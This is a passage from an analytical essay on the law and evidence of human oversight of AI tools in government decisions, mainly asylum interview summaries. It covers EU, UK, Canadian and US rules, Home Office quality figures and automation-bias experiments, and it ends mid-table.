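The European Commission's online copy of *Article 14* includes the last two points. Article 26 requires the authority using the system to follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system works, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

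These articles mostly describe what the official must be able to do, not what she must do in each case. She has most of the listed abilities if she understands that summaries can omit facts, is allowed to disregard a summary, and can open the transcript with one click, even if she never opens it. A regulator could still object that such oversight is not effective, since Article 14 is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people's rights, among other things.

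*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess whether oversight is effective. An inspector can confirm within minutes that a stop button works, but to find out whether officials notice omissions, she would have to watch them work on files with known errors.

Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as when a system compares faces on camera with those in a database. The authority may not act on an identification unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. If the system matched Mrs K. to someone on a police list, two people would each have to compare the images or find other evidence that she was that person.

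However, EU or national law can remove the two-person requirement in asylum, migration, border control and law enforcement on the grounds that it is disproportionate, according to the text of the Act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. A wrong identification in these fields can do serious harm.

The high-risk rules may not apply to a summarising tool. The Act exempts some systems that only carry out a preparatory task, provided that they do not profile people or pose a significant risk of harm. A supplier could claim that condensing an interview only prepares the official's assessment. Mrs K.'s lawyer could reply that the summary materially influenced the outcome because it determined which facts the official saw. A supplier that relies on the exemption must document its assessment and, as Freshfields points out, still register the system in an EU database.

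The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national supervisors were not ready.

| Type of high-risk system | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, including asylum and benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
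| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

An older system is one that was already on the market or in service before the relevant duties began. If an authority introduces a high-risk tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design, the authority may have until August 2030 to comply. The grace period also covers later copies of the same model.

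The Omnibus weakened a related duty on training but did not amend Articles 14 and 26. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level. Once Article 26 applies, an authority will still have to choose competent people to oversee its high-risk systems.

### Rules in Britain, Canada and the United States

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone.

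The Act also gives authorities more freedom to automate. They may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they inform the person, let her make representations and contest the decision, and provide human intervention on request. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health and political opinions. Mrs K.'s claim would probably involve such data, so the British government could not rely on the general permission alone to refuse it automatically.

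The Act does not specify how much of a file the official must read. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gives more detail in its guidance on AI, which it originally wrote for the old Article 22. Under this guidance, reviewers should not routinely apply a recommendation. They need the authority and competence to go against it, and should weigh it against all the available input data and any other relevant factors.

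In Mrs K.'s case, the input data would include the 50-page transcript. On a strict reading, the guidance requires the official to consider much more than the summary, which comes close to a duty to verify the facts. But guidance is not a statute, and the 2025 Act allows ministers to make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making bases the official's role on the likely effect of the decision. It divides systems into four impact levels. A system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. A refusal of asylum would presumably fall in one of the higher levels, and the department would still have to work out which evidence the official should read first.

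In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which governs US federal agencies' use of AI. Under the memorandum, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or other significant effects on someone's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before using it, train the people who operate it, provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability, and offer affected people a way to appeal. The memorandum does not require an official to verify the evidence in every case, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive some requirements.

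*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* mentions similar but less specific requirements for human involvement in Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa.

### How few rules require verification

The table sorts the main rules by the least they require of an official.

| Rule | Least it requires | What this means in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR, including SCHUFA | Presence | Take a real part in the decision, or intervene on request if the law allows automation |
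| *Commission v Spain* | Verification | Establish that the person is a threat before acting on the alert |
| *Ligue des droits humains* | Verification | Review each passenger match individually |
| AI Act, general oversight duties | Ability to intervene | Understand, override or stop the system |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Verification | Two people confirm the identification, unless an exception applies |
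| UK Act of 2025 | Presence | Be meaningfully involved, or intervene on request |
| ICO guidance | Close to verification | Weigh the recommendation against all the available data |
| Canadian directive | Presence | Make the final decision at the two higher impact levels |
| US memorandum | Ability to intervene | Provide oversight suited to a high-impact use |

The three clear duties to verify all arise when a system has singled someone out. An alert, match or identification gives the official a specific claim to test, and she knows that acting on it may harm the person. A summary that omits page 41 gives her no such prompt to check. None of the three duties would require her to compare the summary with the transcript, so Mrs K. would have to rely on the more general duty of careful examination.

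Regulators have answered the complaint that some of these rules require only an official's presence. In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities warned that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by inventing a human role. Oversight must be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. On this view, a decision is still solely automated if the official approves every recommendation without looking at the file. The Dutch data protection authority has since developed more practical criteria.

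This is a serious answer because it prevents an authority from escaping the rules just by having an official sign the decision. Its effect in practice depends on what happens when a decision counts as automated. In the EU, the decision is then unlawful unless a law permits the automation. In the UK, the authority can often continue if it provides the required safeguards, so it has less to lose if its officials barely look at the files. Even officials who try to check may be unable to do it well, according to Ben Green, a critic of human oversight policies.

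The regulators' reply also works better for recommendations than for summaries. If a program recommends refusal and the official signs, it is reasonable to say that the program decided. Mrs K.'s official, by contrast, might think about the three-sentence summary for an hour, reject a colleague's advice and write her own reasons. Her involvement would not be token in the ordinary sense, but she would still not know that the police had asked for Mrs K. by name.

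## The case that automated assessment can be as thorough as an official's

Supporters of automation argue that an authority should compare a tool with the officials it actually employs, working to their usual deadlines, and not with the careful reader that defenders of human checks usually have in mind. Many officials, they say, do not read the file carefully, so software could examine some cases at least as thoroughly as they do.

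### The argument from human limits

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, make this argument from US administrative law. They first point out that working memory holds only a little at a time, that tired people process information badly, and that most people favour information that confirms what they already believe. An official who reaches page 41 late in the afternoon, already convinced that the police wanted only Mrs K.'s husband, may well skim an answer about her mother's health. A program does not get tired, although it can still give answers the wrong weight.

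Officials also differ from one another. Coglianese and Lai cite a 2011 analysis of US disability benefits in which results varied markedly between officials. Some of that variation could come from differences in the claims each official received. Any variation that does not would mean a claimant's chances depend on which official handles her claim.

Coglianese and Lai judge an AI tool by whether it is likely to do better than the current arrangements at a specific task. They do not claim that AI tools are free of error, and they accept that a tool can learn bias from past decisions. But they think human limitations "almost singlehandedly make the case" for using AI in government.

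Galetta and Hofmann add that automated systems can process far more information than people, and faster, and can match records from different sources, such as claims, payments and demographic data. A benefits office could use one to compare every claimant's declared income with tax records, while its staff might have time to check only a few. In Mrs K.'s case, a program might find four other applicants from her town who described police visits to their relatives. Even if the law allowed her official to open those files, the official would have no reason to look for them.

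Automated assessment is also attractive because it is consistent. If officials overlook threats made to relatives, an authority has to retrain hundreds of people, but if a shared program makes the same mistake, the authority may only have to correct it once. However, a fault in a shared program affects every case until somebody finds it. A tool that always ignored answers about relatives would be consistent, but it would not assess any claim thoroughly.

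Galetta and Hofmann associate consistency mainly with systems that follow pre-programmed rules, and warn that generative AI may be less consistent. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, reconstructed the prompt behind the department's summarising tool and ran it a hundred times to see how the output changed. The Home Office has not published the real prompt, so his version may behave differently. Still, anyone who claims that a language model treats like cases alike should repeat his test with the real prompt.

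The most impressive results that Coglianese and Lai report come from forecasting. One study projected that an algorithm could cut the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42 per cent with no increase in crime. Another estimated that US environmental regulators could find up to 600 per cent more violators of water pollution rules if an algorithm chose which sites to inspect. In both fields researchers can eventually compare forecasts with events. For example, an inspector who visits a factory will find out whether it breaks the rules. They usually cannot do this for asylum decisions. If the government refuses Mrs K. and she goes home, it may never learn what happened to her, and if she stays, the persecution she fears cannot happen.

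### How well officials examine asylum claims

To say that a tool matches an official, one needs to know how well officials do. The United Kingdom publishes unusually detailed figures. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of asylum casework*, the report of the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, includes the results of the Home Office's routine quality checks on adult asylum decisions. From November 2024 to October 2025, reviewers scored 3,040 decisions:

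| Reviewers' rating | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfactory | 1,630 | 54% |
| Unsatisfactory, but outcome correct | 1,224 | 40% |
| Unsatisfactory and wrong | 186 | 6% |

The last group contains decisions with at least one critical error and an outcome the reviewer considered "probably wrong". It also contains decisions with critical errors on matters such as safeguarding or modern slavery, so some of the 186 outcomes may have been right.

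Officials look fairly good on outcomes, with about 6 per cent wrong, but their examination of cases looks much worse. In 46 per cent of decisions there was at least one significant error, which the Home Office defines as one that requires attention to "serious weaknesses or omissions", or something worse. Many badly examined cases still turned out right, so a tool could equal officials on outcomes while examining cases badly.

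Even these figures are uncertain. The Home Office's own analysis rated 62 per cent of decisions from the same period as satisfactory, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures. Senior caseworkers who checked the work of the department's technical specialists rated only 38 per cent of the decisions they sampled as satisfactory. If experienced staff cannot agree on what makes a decision good, it will be hard to prove that a tool's decisions are as good as an official's.

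In a separate exercise in August and September 2025, the Home Office's Chief Casework Team, not the inspectors, examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. It found that 37 of the 47 (79 per cent) contained too little evidence to support a decision and were "likely to be incorrect". Tuckett's account of this exercise does not use the phrase "probably wrong", which comes from the routine scoring system.

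Tuckett says that the 348 grants came from all the decision-making units, but he does not explain how the team chose the 47. If the team picked them at random, the true share among the 348 was probably between two thirds and nine tenths. If it picked grants that already looked weak, the result is weak evidence about the rest. The Asylum Information Database's *Overview of statistical practice* counts 54,887 positive first decisions in 2025, so the 348 were a small part of the whole. Tuckett calls the work "only one limited exercise".

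A grant made on too little evidence may still be correct. For example, a genuine refugee may receive one after a poor interview in which the official never established why she was in danger. The 37 grants are therefore better evidence that officials were not thorough than that they let in people who had no claim.

Officials did better when they had more time. Between July 2019 and December 2020, the department reached its target of 75 per cent satisfactory decisions in some quarters and narrowly missed it in others. Interviews had no time limit then, and only 2.1 per cent needed a further interview. In 2023 the Home Office introduced a two-hour format, and between October 2024 and June 2025, 17.7 per cent needed a further interview. In Tuckett's survey, 195 of 252 decision makers disagreed that two hours were enough for a thorough interview.

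Coglianese and Lai's test faces a difficulty here, because a tool might do better than officials who are in a hurry but worse than the same officials given another hour. An authority that compares the tool only with its current arrangements could buy software to fix a problem that its own targets caused.

Coglianese and Lai would reply that training and supervising people can be expensive, ineffective or both. The Home Office's experience partly supports them. Between April 2024 and May 2025 it lost decision makers at an annual rate of 42 per cent, and people typically left after about 11 months, taking much of what they had learned with them. Still, the fair comparison is between the tool and whatever else the authority could do with the same money, including hiring better-qualified officials and giving them more time.

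### What appeal results measure

Campaigners and politicians often measure official error by successful appeals. According to the Ministry of Justice's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), judges allowed 39 per cent of the asylum and protection appeals they decided between April and June 2026. Claimants won 60 per cent of the benefit appeals cleared at a hearing. The share was 67 per cent for Personal Independence Payment, a disability benefit, and 45 per cent for Universal Credit, the main payment for people on low incomes.

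The figures of 39 per cent for asylum and 60 per cent for benefits cover only appeals, so they do not measure how often officials get claims wrong overall. Only people who lost have a reason to appeal, and those with hopeless cases may not bother. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) reports that 68 per cent of people refused asylum in 2024-25 appealed. If judges decided all of those appeals and allowed 39 per cent, they would overturn about 27 of every 100 refusals. The real number will differ because many appeals end without a judge's decision.

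The Home Office's *How many people are granted asylum in the UK?* uses a better measure, following the same claimants from start to finish, grouped by year of claim. For each year from 2007 to 2022, the share of claimants with protection or other permission to stay was between 8 and 29 percentage points higher after appeals and reconsiderations than after the first decision. In the year with the largest increase, more than a quarter of claimants with a decision appear to have moved from refusal to permission.

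Some of those refusals may have been correct when officials made them. The National Audit Office notes that waiting can make an appeal more likely to succeed, and that governments change their policies and their view of which countries are safe. Asylum appeals took 72 weeks on average in the latest quarter. If the police searched Mrs K.'s mother's flat again during those 72 weeks, a judge could allow her appeal on evidence that no official or program could have found earlier.

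A more direct sign of error comes from a Home Office unit that reviews a limited number of refusals before the hearing. Tuckett reports that 74 per cent of the asylum refusals it withdrew in 2024 were incorrect or partly flawed, but this figure covers only refusals the department had already chosen to abandon.

Appeals also miss mistakes in the applicant's favour, so the 37 weakly supported grants would never have appeared in the tribunal figures.

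There is good evidence that officials often examine claims poorly, but none of these figures measures how often an official overlooks a relevant fact that is on the page. Comparing officials with a tool that summarises transcripts would require that rate.

### How well models read long files

Recent tests of language models give some support to the case for automated assessment. In *Gavel*, Gemini 2.5 Pro did well at finding filing dates. Afane and colleagues' staged procedure helped models notice missing facts. A model asked to find a specific item may well do so as reliably as a busy official.

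The results for open-ended summaries are much weaker, with frequent omissions in both court and hospital work. Picking out the visit to Mrs K.'s mother falls somewhere between these tasks. The visit is mentioned in one place, as a date would be, but a reader can see why it matters only by connecting it with the husband's arrest and Mrs K.'s own departure.

Neither kind of test shows that a tool is as thorough as an official in asylum work. Court records and hospital notes differ from interviews in which a frightened person describes events out of order, through an interpreter. A tool's omission rate also means little without the rate for officials reading the same material. For example, a tool's summary might have five omissions where an official's own notes have eight.

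The tools authorities use may also be older than the ones researchers test. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the Open Rights Group, a campaign group, states that the Home Office's two asylum tools, one for summarising interviews and one for searching country policy, both run on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. Illingworth points out that no published government document names the model, so the claim rests on the group's account of what it obtained. If that account is right, the Home Office is using an older model than GPT 5.2, which Afane and colleagues tested, or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

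Good results for GPT 5.2 would not prove that the Home Office's summaries are thorough. Illingworth reports that 45 of the 203 summaries the department checked failed, but this does not prove that newer models would do as badly. An official deciding Mrs K.'s claim has to rely on the tool the department has installed.

### When the facts are not in the file

Reading every page of a file does not help if the file lacks the decisive fact. The National Audit Office found that some asylum cases reach the next team with missing or insufficient evidence, so officials have to get more documents or hold a second interview. The problem in the 37 weakly supported grants was too little evidence, which faster reading would not have fixed.

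The Home Office has tried to collect more information at the start through questionnaires and longer screening. In trials, officials could have decided only 3.14 per cent of cases without a full interview after longer screening, and 2.6 per cent after questionnaires. Tuckett says the share could rise, to 4.3 per cent for questionnaires.

Supporters can answer that a tool could be useful by alerting the official to a missing fact, even if it could not supply that fact. A program with a list of what a grant requires might have stopped many of the 37 decisions by reporting that the file did not yet support them. In Mrs K.'s case, it could have flagged that nobody had asked which police unit came to the flat.

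This is a good answer, and the staged procedure of Afane and colleagues makes it plausible. It works best where the law gives a fairly complete list of requirements, as in unemployment insurance. In an asylum case, the missing fact may be one that no list anticipates. If Mrs K. had never mentioned the visit, a program could have suggested asking about threats to relatives, but only if its designers or its training had led it to raise that question.

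Other databases can fill some gaps too. An employer's payroll record may settle whether a claimant worked in May. But the police force that Mrs K. fears is unlikely to give the Home Office access to its list of suspects.

### Credibility and questioning

Asylum decisions often depend on whether the official believes the applicant. An official might ask Mrs K. how her mother knew that the visitors were policemen. She might answer that one of them was a neighbour's son, which would add a detail that the official could test. Someone who only analyses the transcript cannot ask the question.

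Good questioning is therefore part of thoroughness, but officials often do it badly. Reviewers rated only 64 per cent of sampled asylum interviews satisfactory in the year to October 2025. Inspectors who read 102 case files found officials asking applicants to keep their answers short and failing to explore important facts. More than 80 per cent of the decision makers who answered the survey liked using partly scripted interview guides, but inspectors found signs that officials with a script were not listening to the applicant. An official who follows a script and ignores unexpected answers has little advantage over an automated system.

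Supporters of automated assessment can also treat questioning and analysis as separate tasks. A program can compare the dates in an interview with those in a medical letter, and it may notice contradictions that a person would miss. An official who did not conduct the interview also has only the transcript. But in Tuckett's survey, 73 per cent of decision makers said their unit always or often had the same official conduct the interview and make the decision. The program should therefore usually be compared with an official who could have asked follow-up questions.

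If a program were one day to conduct the interview, supporters would need evidence that applicants disclose as much to software as to an official, including about torture or sexual violence. A tool's ability to find contradictions would not show this, and traumatised applicants may contradict themselves while telling the truth.

### Patterns in past cases and findings about one person

Galetta and Hofmann observe that many algorithms calculate outcomes from correlations in past data, but the legal test concerns the applicant's own risk. Even if 90 per cent of earlier applicants who left on their own passports did not qualify for asylum, that would not establish that the police have no interest in Mrs K., who may belong to the other 10 per cent.

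Officials also reason from generalisations. An official who thinks that wanted people cannot leave through an airport is relying on a pattern, possibly a worse one than the program's, since hers may come from a few cases she remembers. A statistical pattern can at least be written down and checked. On this reply, the mistake is to treat any generalisation as conclusive, whether it comes from software or from an official's experience.

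The reply rebuts the claim that statistics have no place in a decision, but it is less convincing as a defence of a tool that scores asylum claims. Coglianese and Lai note that machine-learning systems need goals stated "with mathematical precision". A designer cannot easily give a program the goal of identifying everyone with a good reason to fear persecution, because no dataset records who those people are. The designer would probably train it on past decisions instead. If many past grants had as little evidence behind them as the 37, and many refusals were later overturned on appeal, the program would learn to reproduce officials' mistakes. Evidence that officials decide badly is therefore also a reason to distrust a tool trained on their decisions.

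A summary is different because it does not predict whether Mrs K. qualifies. If the tool quotes her answer on page 41, the official has evidence about Mrs K. herself, even though the tool is statistical. Statistical patterns could still affect what the summary leaves out. A model may have learned that arrests and party membership usually matter in asylum claims and that a mother's health usually does not. It would then be most likely to omit unusual facts, which a hurried official is also most likely to miss.

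### Where parity is shown, plausible or untested

| Task | Parity with officials | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Applying a correctly coded rule in the same way every time | Shown | The same data produce the same result |
| Forecasting events that people can later observe | Shown in some studies | Projected gains in bail decisions and pollution inspections |
| Matching records across databases | Shown for speed, not for accuracy | Five in six of the matched air passengers were wrong matches |
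| Finding a specified item, such as a date | Plausible | Strong results on court records |
| Noticing that a required fact is missing | Plausible | 89 per cent correct, but on tidy invented claims |
| Summarising a long asylum interview | Untested | The court and hospital tests did not compare tools with asylum officials |
| Judging whether an applicant is truthful | Untested | The answer may depend on questions nobody has asked |

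Norway already relies on the first of these abilities. Galetta and Hofmann report that it automates most individual tax decisions and more than 70 per cent of applications to its student loan fund. This suggests that the approach is practical for routine claims, though it does not show how many claims the programs get wrong.

An authority could fairly easily test how thoroughly a tool summarises asylum interviews. Experienced asylum lawyers would read 200 old transcripts and list the relevant facts in each. Officials with their normal workload would then read the same transcripts and make notes, while the tool summarised them. If officials recorded 80 per cent of the listed facts and the tool 85 per cent, supporters would have evidence that the tool is at least as thorough as officials at that task. A second group of officials, given twice as long to read, would show how much of the difference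 was due to time pressure.

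## The case that officials do not catch the errors

Testing a tool and an official separately would not predict how well they work together. An official who may notice the answer on page 41 when she reads Mrs K.'s transcript without the tool may miss it if she first reads a summary that does not mention the police. Critics of human oversight believe officials using a tool usually catch too few of its errors for their check to protect anyone.

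### Green's argument

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) collected 41 documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight. They are 23 laws or bills, eight pieces of official guidance, and ten documents on risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare. He uses "human oversight" to mean only a person's judgment on a particular output, which is narrower than the usual sense.

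Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen require that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. All of them rely on a person being able to tell when an output is wrong. Green found that policymakers often appealed to rights and dignity but rarely cited evidence that human checks protect them. The documents that did cite research on how people use algorithms mostly expressed doubts.

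He expects each kind of policy to fail. Restrictions on solely automated decisions miss many of the tools that people complain about most, because a judge or social worker already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid such a restriction by adding an official who approves everything. Twelve of these laws let people ask for a human review afterwards, but they have to know about this right, and the decision may already have harmed them.

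Policies that rely on discretion assume that officials will use it well. Green cites London police who judged facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often departed from risk scores, but mainly to detain people whose scores favored release. They also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green attributes both the police's excessive trust and the judges' misplaced overrides to the difficulty of assessing an output's quality.

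The judges' decisions are less clear evidence than the police matches. A face match is either right or wrong, but a judge who detains someone may be considering something the score ignores, and nobody can observe what the defendant would have done if released. The racial difference is harder to defend this way. Green also mentions a finding against his argument, that staff in Allegheny County overrode many of the child-welfare screening tool's errors.

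Policies that require meaningful involvement say that officials must understand how the tool works, consider all the relevant information, and be free to disagree with the output. Green replies that most officials in serious cases are already free to disagree. In the studies he cites, explanations of an output did not help people use it better, and sometimes made them trust wrong outputs more. People who saw a risk score also gave more weight to risk than to other considerations, often without realising it.

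The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. An authority adopts a tool because it does some task better than the staff, then asks the same staff to check it. Green adds that judging a prediction is harder than making one. Green's point is persuasive for risk scores, where the official may have no better information than the tool, but less so for Mrs K.'s summary. There, the official can open the transcript and use her ordinary skills to find what is missing in perhaps an hour.

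Green's other main claim is that people may accept a tool they would otherwise reject if they believe an official will catch its errors. His main example is *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis* (2016), in which the state's supreme court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of being arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness and required warnings to accompany it, but relied on judges' discretion to deal with those doubts. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score.

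Green finds this reasoning circular. A score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. He thinks the court should have asked whether COMPAS was good enough to show a judge at all.

Green also argues that human oversight shifts blame for a system's errors onto the people who use it. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief later blamed "sloppy" investigative work, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated better, but they had not chosen the system. Green would therefore require agencies to justify a tool publicly before using it, with evidence that human oversight of it works.

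The political claim is harder to test than the psychological one. Nobody knows whether Wisconsin would have banned COMPAS if it could not have relied on judges' discretion. It might have allowed the score anyway, with fewer warnings.

### Discretion in appearance only

Galetta and Hofmann reach a similar conclusion without relying much on psychology. They compare some semi-automated decisions to a *trompe-l'œil*, a painting that tricks viewers into seeing a real object. An outsider sees an official making a decision, but software has selected and processed most of what the official knows about the case. They say the official's discretion may be "illusory" if she cannot double-check the result.

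Even a perfectly attentive official would miss errors if she could not repeat the tool's search. Galetta and Hofmann suggest that what outsiders see as bias may look to the official like a procedure that pushes her towards one result. Training her to recognise automation bias would not remove that pressure.

The argument is strongest for search tools. If a program selects five country reports from three thousand, the official can read the five but has no practical way to find out what the others contain. With an interview summary, the whole transcript is in the file, so Mrs K.'s official has real discretion if her workload lets her read it.

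### How officials come to miss errors

Researchers divide the errors that automation bias causes into two types. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong output despite evidence against it. In an *omission error*, the person fails to act because the tool did not alert them. An omission error is the official's mistake, whereas an omission is a fact missing from the output. Such an omission can easily lead to an omission error.

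Suppose Mrs K. left her country in January according to the summary, but in June according to the transcript. An official who has read both and still writes "January" makes a commission error. If the official never considers the police visit because it is not in the summary, she makes an omission error.

**Anchoring** is the influence of a first impression on later judgments. The summary presents Mrs K.'s claim as a case about her husband's arrest. An official who reads the transcript with that in mind may take the answer on page 41 to be about the mother's health, as the interviewer perhaps did. She may therefore still miss the omission after opening the source document. A similar effect may explain why people in Green's sources gave more weight to risk after seeing a risk score.

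Time pressure makes a thorough check less likely. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on institutions that review AI output, expresses the limit as

V × L ≤ C,

where V is the number of outputs, L the time needed to review each one properly, and C the reviewers' available time. If a team has 30 summaries to check and each takes two hours, it needs 60 hours. With only 40 hours available, it must skip some summaries or skim them. Naito calls the inequality an uncalibrated hypothesis, but cites evidence from patent offices that fits it. When a promotion reduced the hours that examiners had for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less often valid.

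*Flow-by-Flow* also gives a reason to doubt that hiring will solve the problem. If the review workload grows by 30 per cent a year, doubling the reviewers' capacity delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. This applies where submissions can keep growing, as in patent offices, but might not apply to an authority with a stable caseload.

*Computer Says No* (2021) cites research in which reducing people's mental load also reduced automation bias. A summarising tool could therefore improve the official's check by saving her time, but only if the authority lets her spend that time on checking instead of raising her target.

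Naito reports that reviewers also check less when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of those that remain, but gives no figures for the effect. Suppose an official decides five claims a week and the tool leaves a decisive fact out of two summaries in every hundred. She will receive a bad summary about once every ten weeks. If she catches one in five of them, she will find about one a year. The rest of the time she will find nothing wrong, and may conclude that reading the transcripts is a waste of time.

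### What the experiments found

Research on automation bias began largely in aviation. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simulator with a computer aid to people who flew it without one. The aid monitored the systems and recommended actions, and it was very reliable but not perfect. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The students without it performed better.

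Students in a basic simulator are very different from officials reading asylum files. In another experiment, Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots of planes with computerised cockpits. The researchers tried to make some of the pilots feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. However, the researchers found this only in a later analysis, and careful pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

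The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing signals they had expected but that had not appeared. If officials do the same, an official could sincerely report that she had checked a summary against the transcript when she had not. Her signature on a form would then be poor evidence that she had checked the summary.

Skitka and colleagues also found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss a problem that the automation did not report. Training on automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. These results are discouraging for summaries, in which omissions seem to be more common than false statements. The crew result does not count directly against the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches, which requires each person to verify the match separately.

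Experiments closer to public administration have produced less support for automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, gave participants in the Netherlands a prediction of teachers' performance and other evidence that contradicted it. Participants who believed the prediction came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it than those who believed it came from a human expert. A later experiment with 1,345 Dutch civil servants found no automation bias either.

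These results show that participants did not defer to algorithms more than to experts, but participants could still have missed errors by following bad advice from both equally. In one of the earlier experiments, people were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern. The researchers suggest that a recent scandal over childcare benefits had made them more aware of discrimination.

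The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment on discrimination with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, either to hire or to lend money to. The applicants were real people who had earlier completed an adding-up task or a game about repaying a loan, and the participants' pay depended on how a chosen applicant had done.

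About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third had advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from a "generic" system that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told those who received advice which system it came from, and warned users of the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the generic AI system as readily as the fair one. Those without AI tended to favour women. This preference disappeared among those using the fair system, while those using the generic system tended to favour men. EU Policy Lab (2025), a European Commission team, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

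However, Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference abstract that participants followed the tool's advice in only 55 per cent of cases. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time. Most participants would have earned more by always following it. The researchers therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject a tool's advice, rather than automation bias.

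The experiment suggests that people can reject much of a tool's advice and still adopt its bias. One reason may be that the bias is hard to see in a single case. Choosing a man over a woman in one pair is not obviously a mistake, and the pattern appears only across hundreds of choices. An official who decides one claim at a time would have the same difficulty.

A more recent experiment, *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public. The military group was less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI, which the paper interprets as a sign that training in decision-making helps. The two groups probably differ in much more than training, so this is only modest evidence that training officials would help. The paper also finds that reducing automation bias does not necessarily reduce algorithm aversion,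 so an official who has learned not to trust a tool blindly may still reject it when it is right.

None of these experiments asked people to compare a summary with a long file. The closest evidence is the physician study that Fox and colleagues cite, which was more encouraging, so the pilots' results may not apply to everyone who reads a summary.

The widest evidence comes from a meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages relative to how widely individual results vary. Values around 0.2 count as small.

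| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same comparison where people alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same comparison where the AI alone beat people | −0.54 |

People therefore did better with AI than without it, but on average the stronger of the two, person or AI, would have done better alone. When the AI was stronger, adding a person made the result worse. These results support giving officials a tool to help them, but they also suggest that an authority should not expect better results from adding an official to catch the errors of a tool that already outperforms the official.

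One set of experiments in the meta-analysis used the same design for different tasks. An AI system alone detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone with 55 per cent, and the two together with 69 per cent. The AI also identified birds with 73 per cent accuracy, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

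In line with Green's argument, telling people how confident the AI was or explaining its output made no significant difference on average. But the experiments varied widely, and many used students or paid online workers on short tasks. All came out before mid-2023, so they provide little evidence about current language models.

### When a check lowers the error rate

The effect of a check depends on three quantities:

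- p, the tool's error rate
- d, the catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs that the official detects and corrects
- f, the rate of false overrides, which is the share of correct outputs that she wrongly changes.

Of the wrong outputs, she fails to correct p(1−d). Of the correct ones, which make up 1−p of the total, she spoils (1−p)f. The residual error, or share of cases still wrong after her check, is therefore

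R = p(1−d) + (1−p)f.

The two illustrations below use invented figures for 1,000 cases. In Illustration A, the tool is poor and the official is attentive, with p = 20%, d = 60% and f = 1%. In Illustration B, the tool is much better but the official has become less attentive, with p = 2%, d = 20% and f = 1%.

| Per 1,000 cases | Illustration A | Illustration B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs from the tool | 200 | 20 |
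| Wrong outputs the official corrects | 120 | 4 |
| Wrong outputs that remain | 80 | 16 |
| Correct outputs she wrongly changes | 8 | about 10 |
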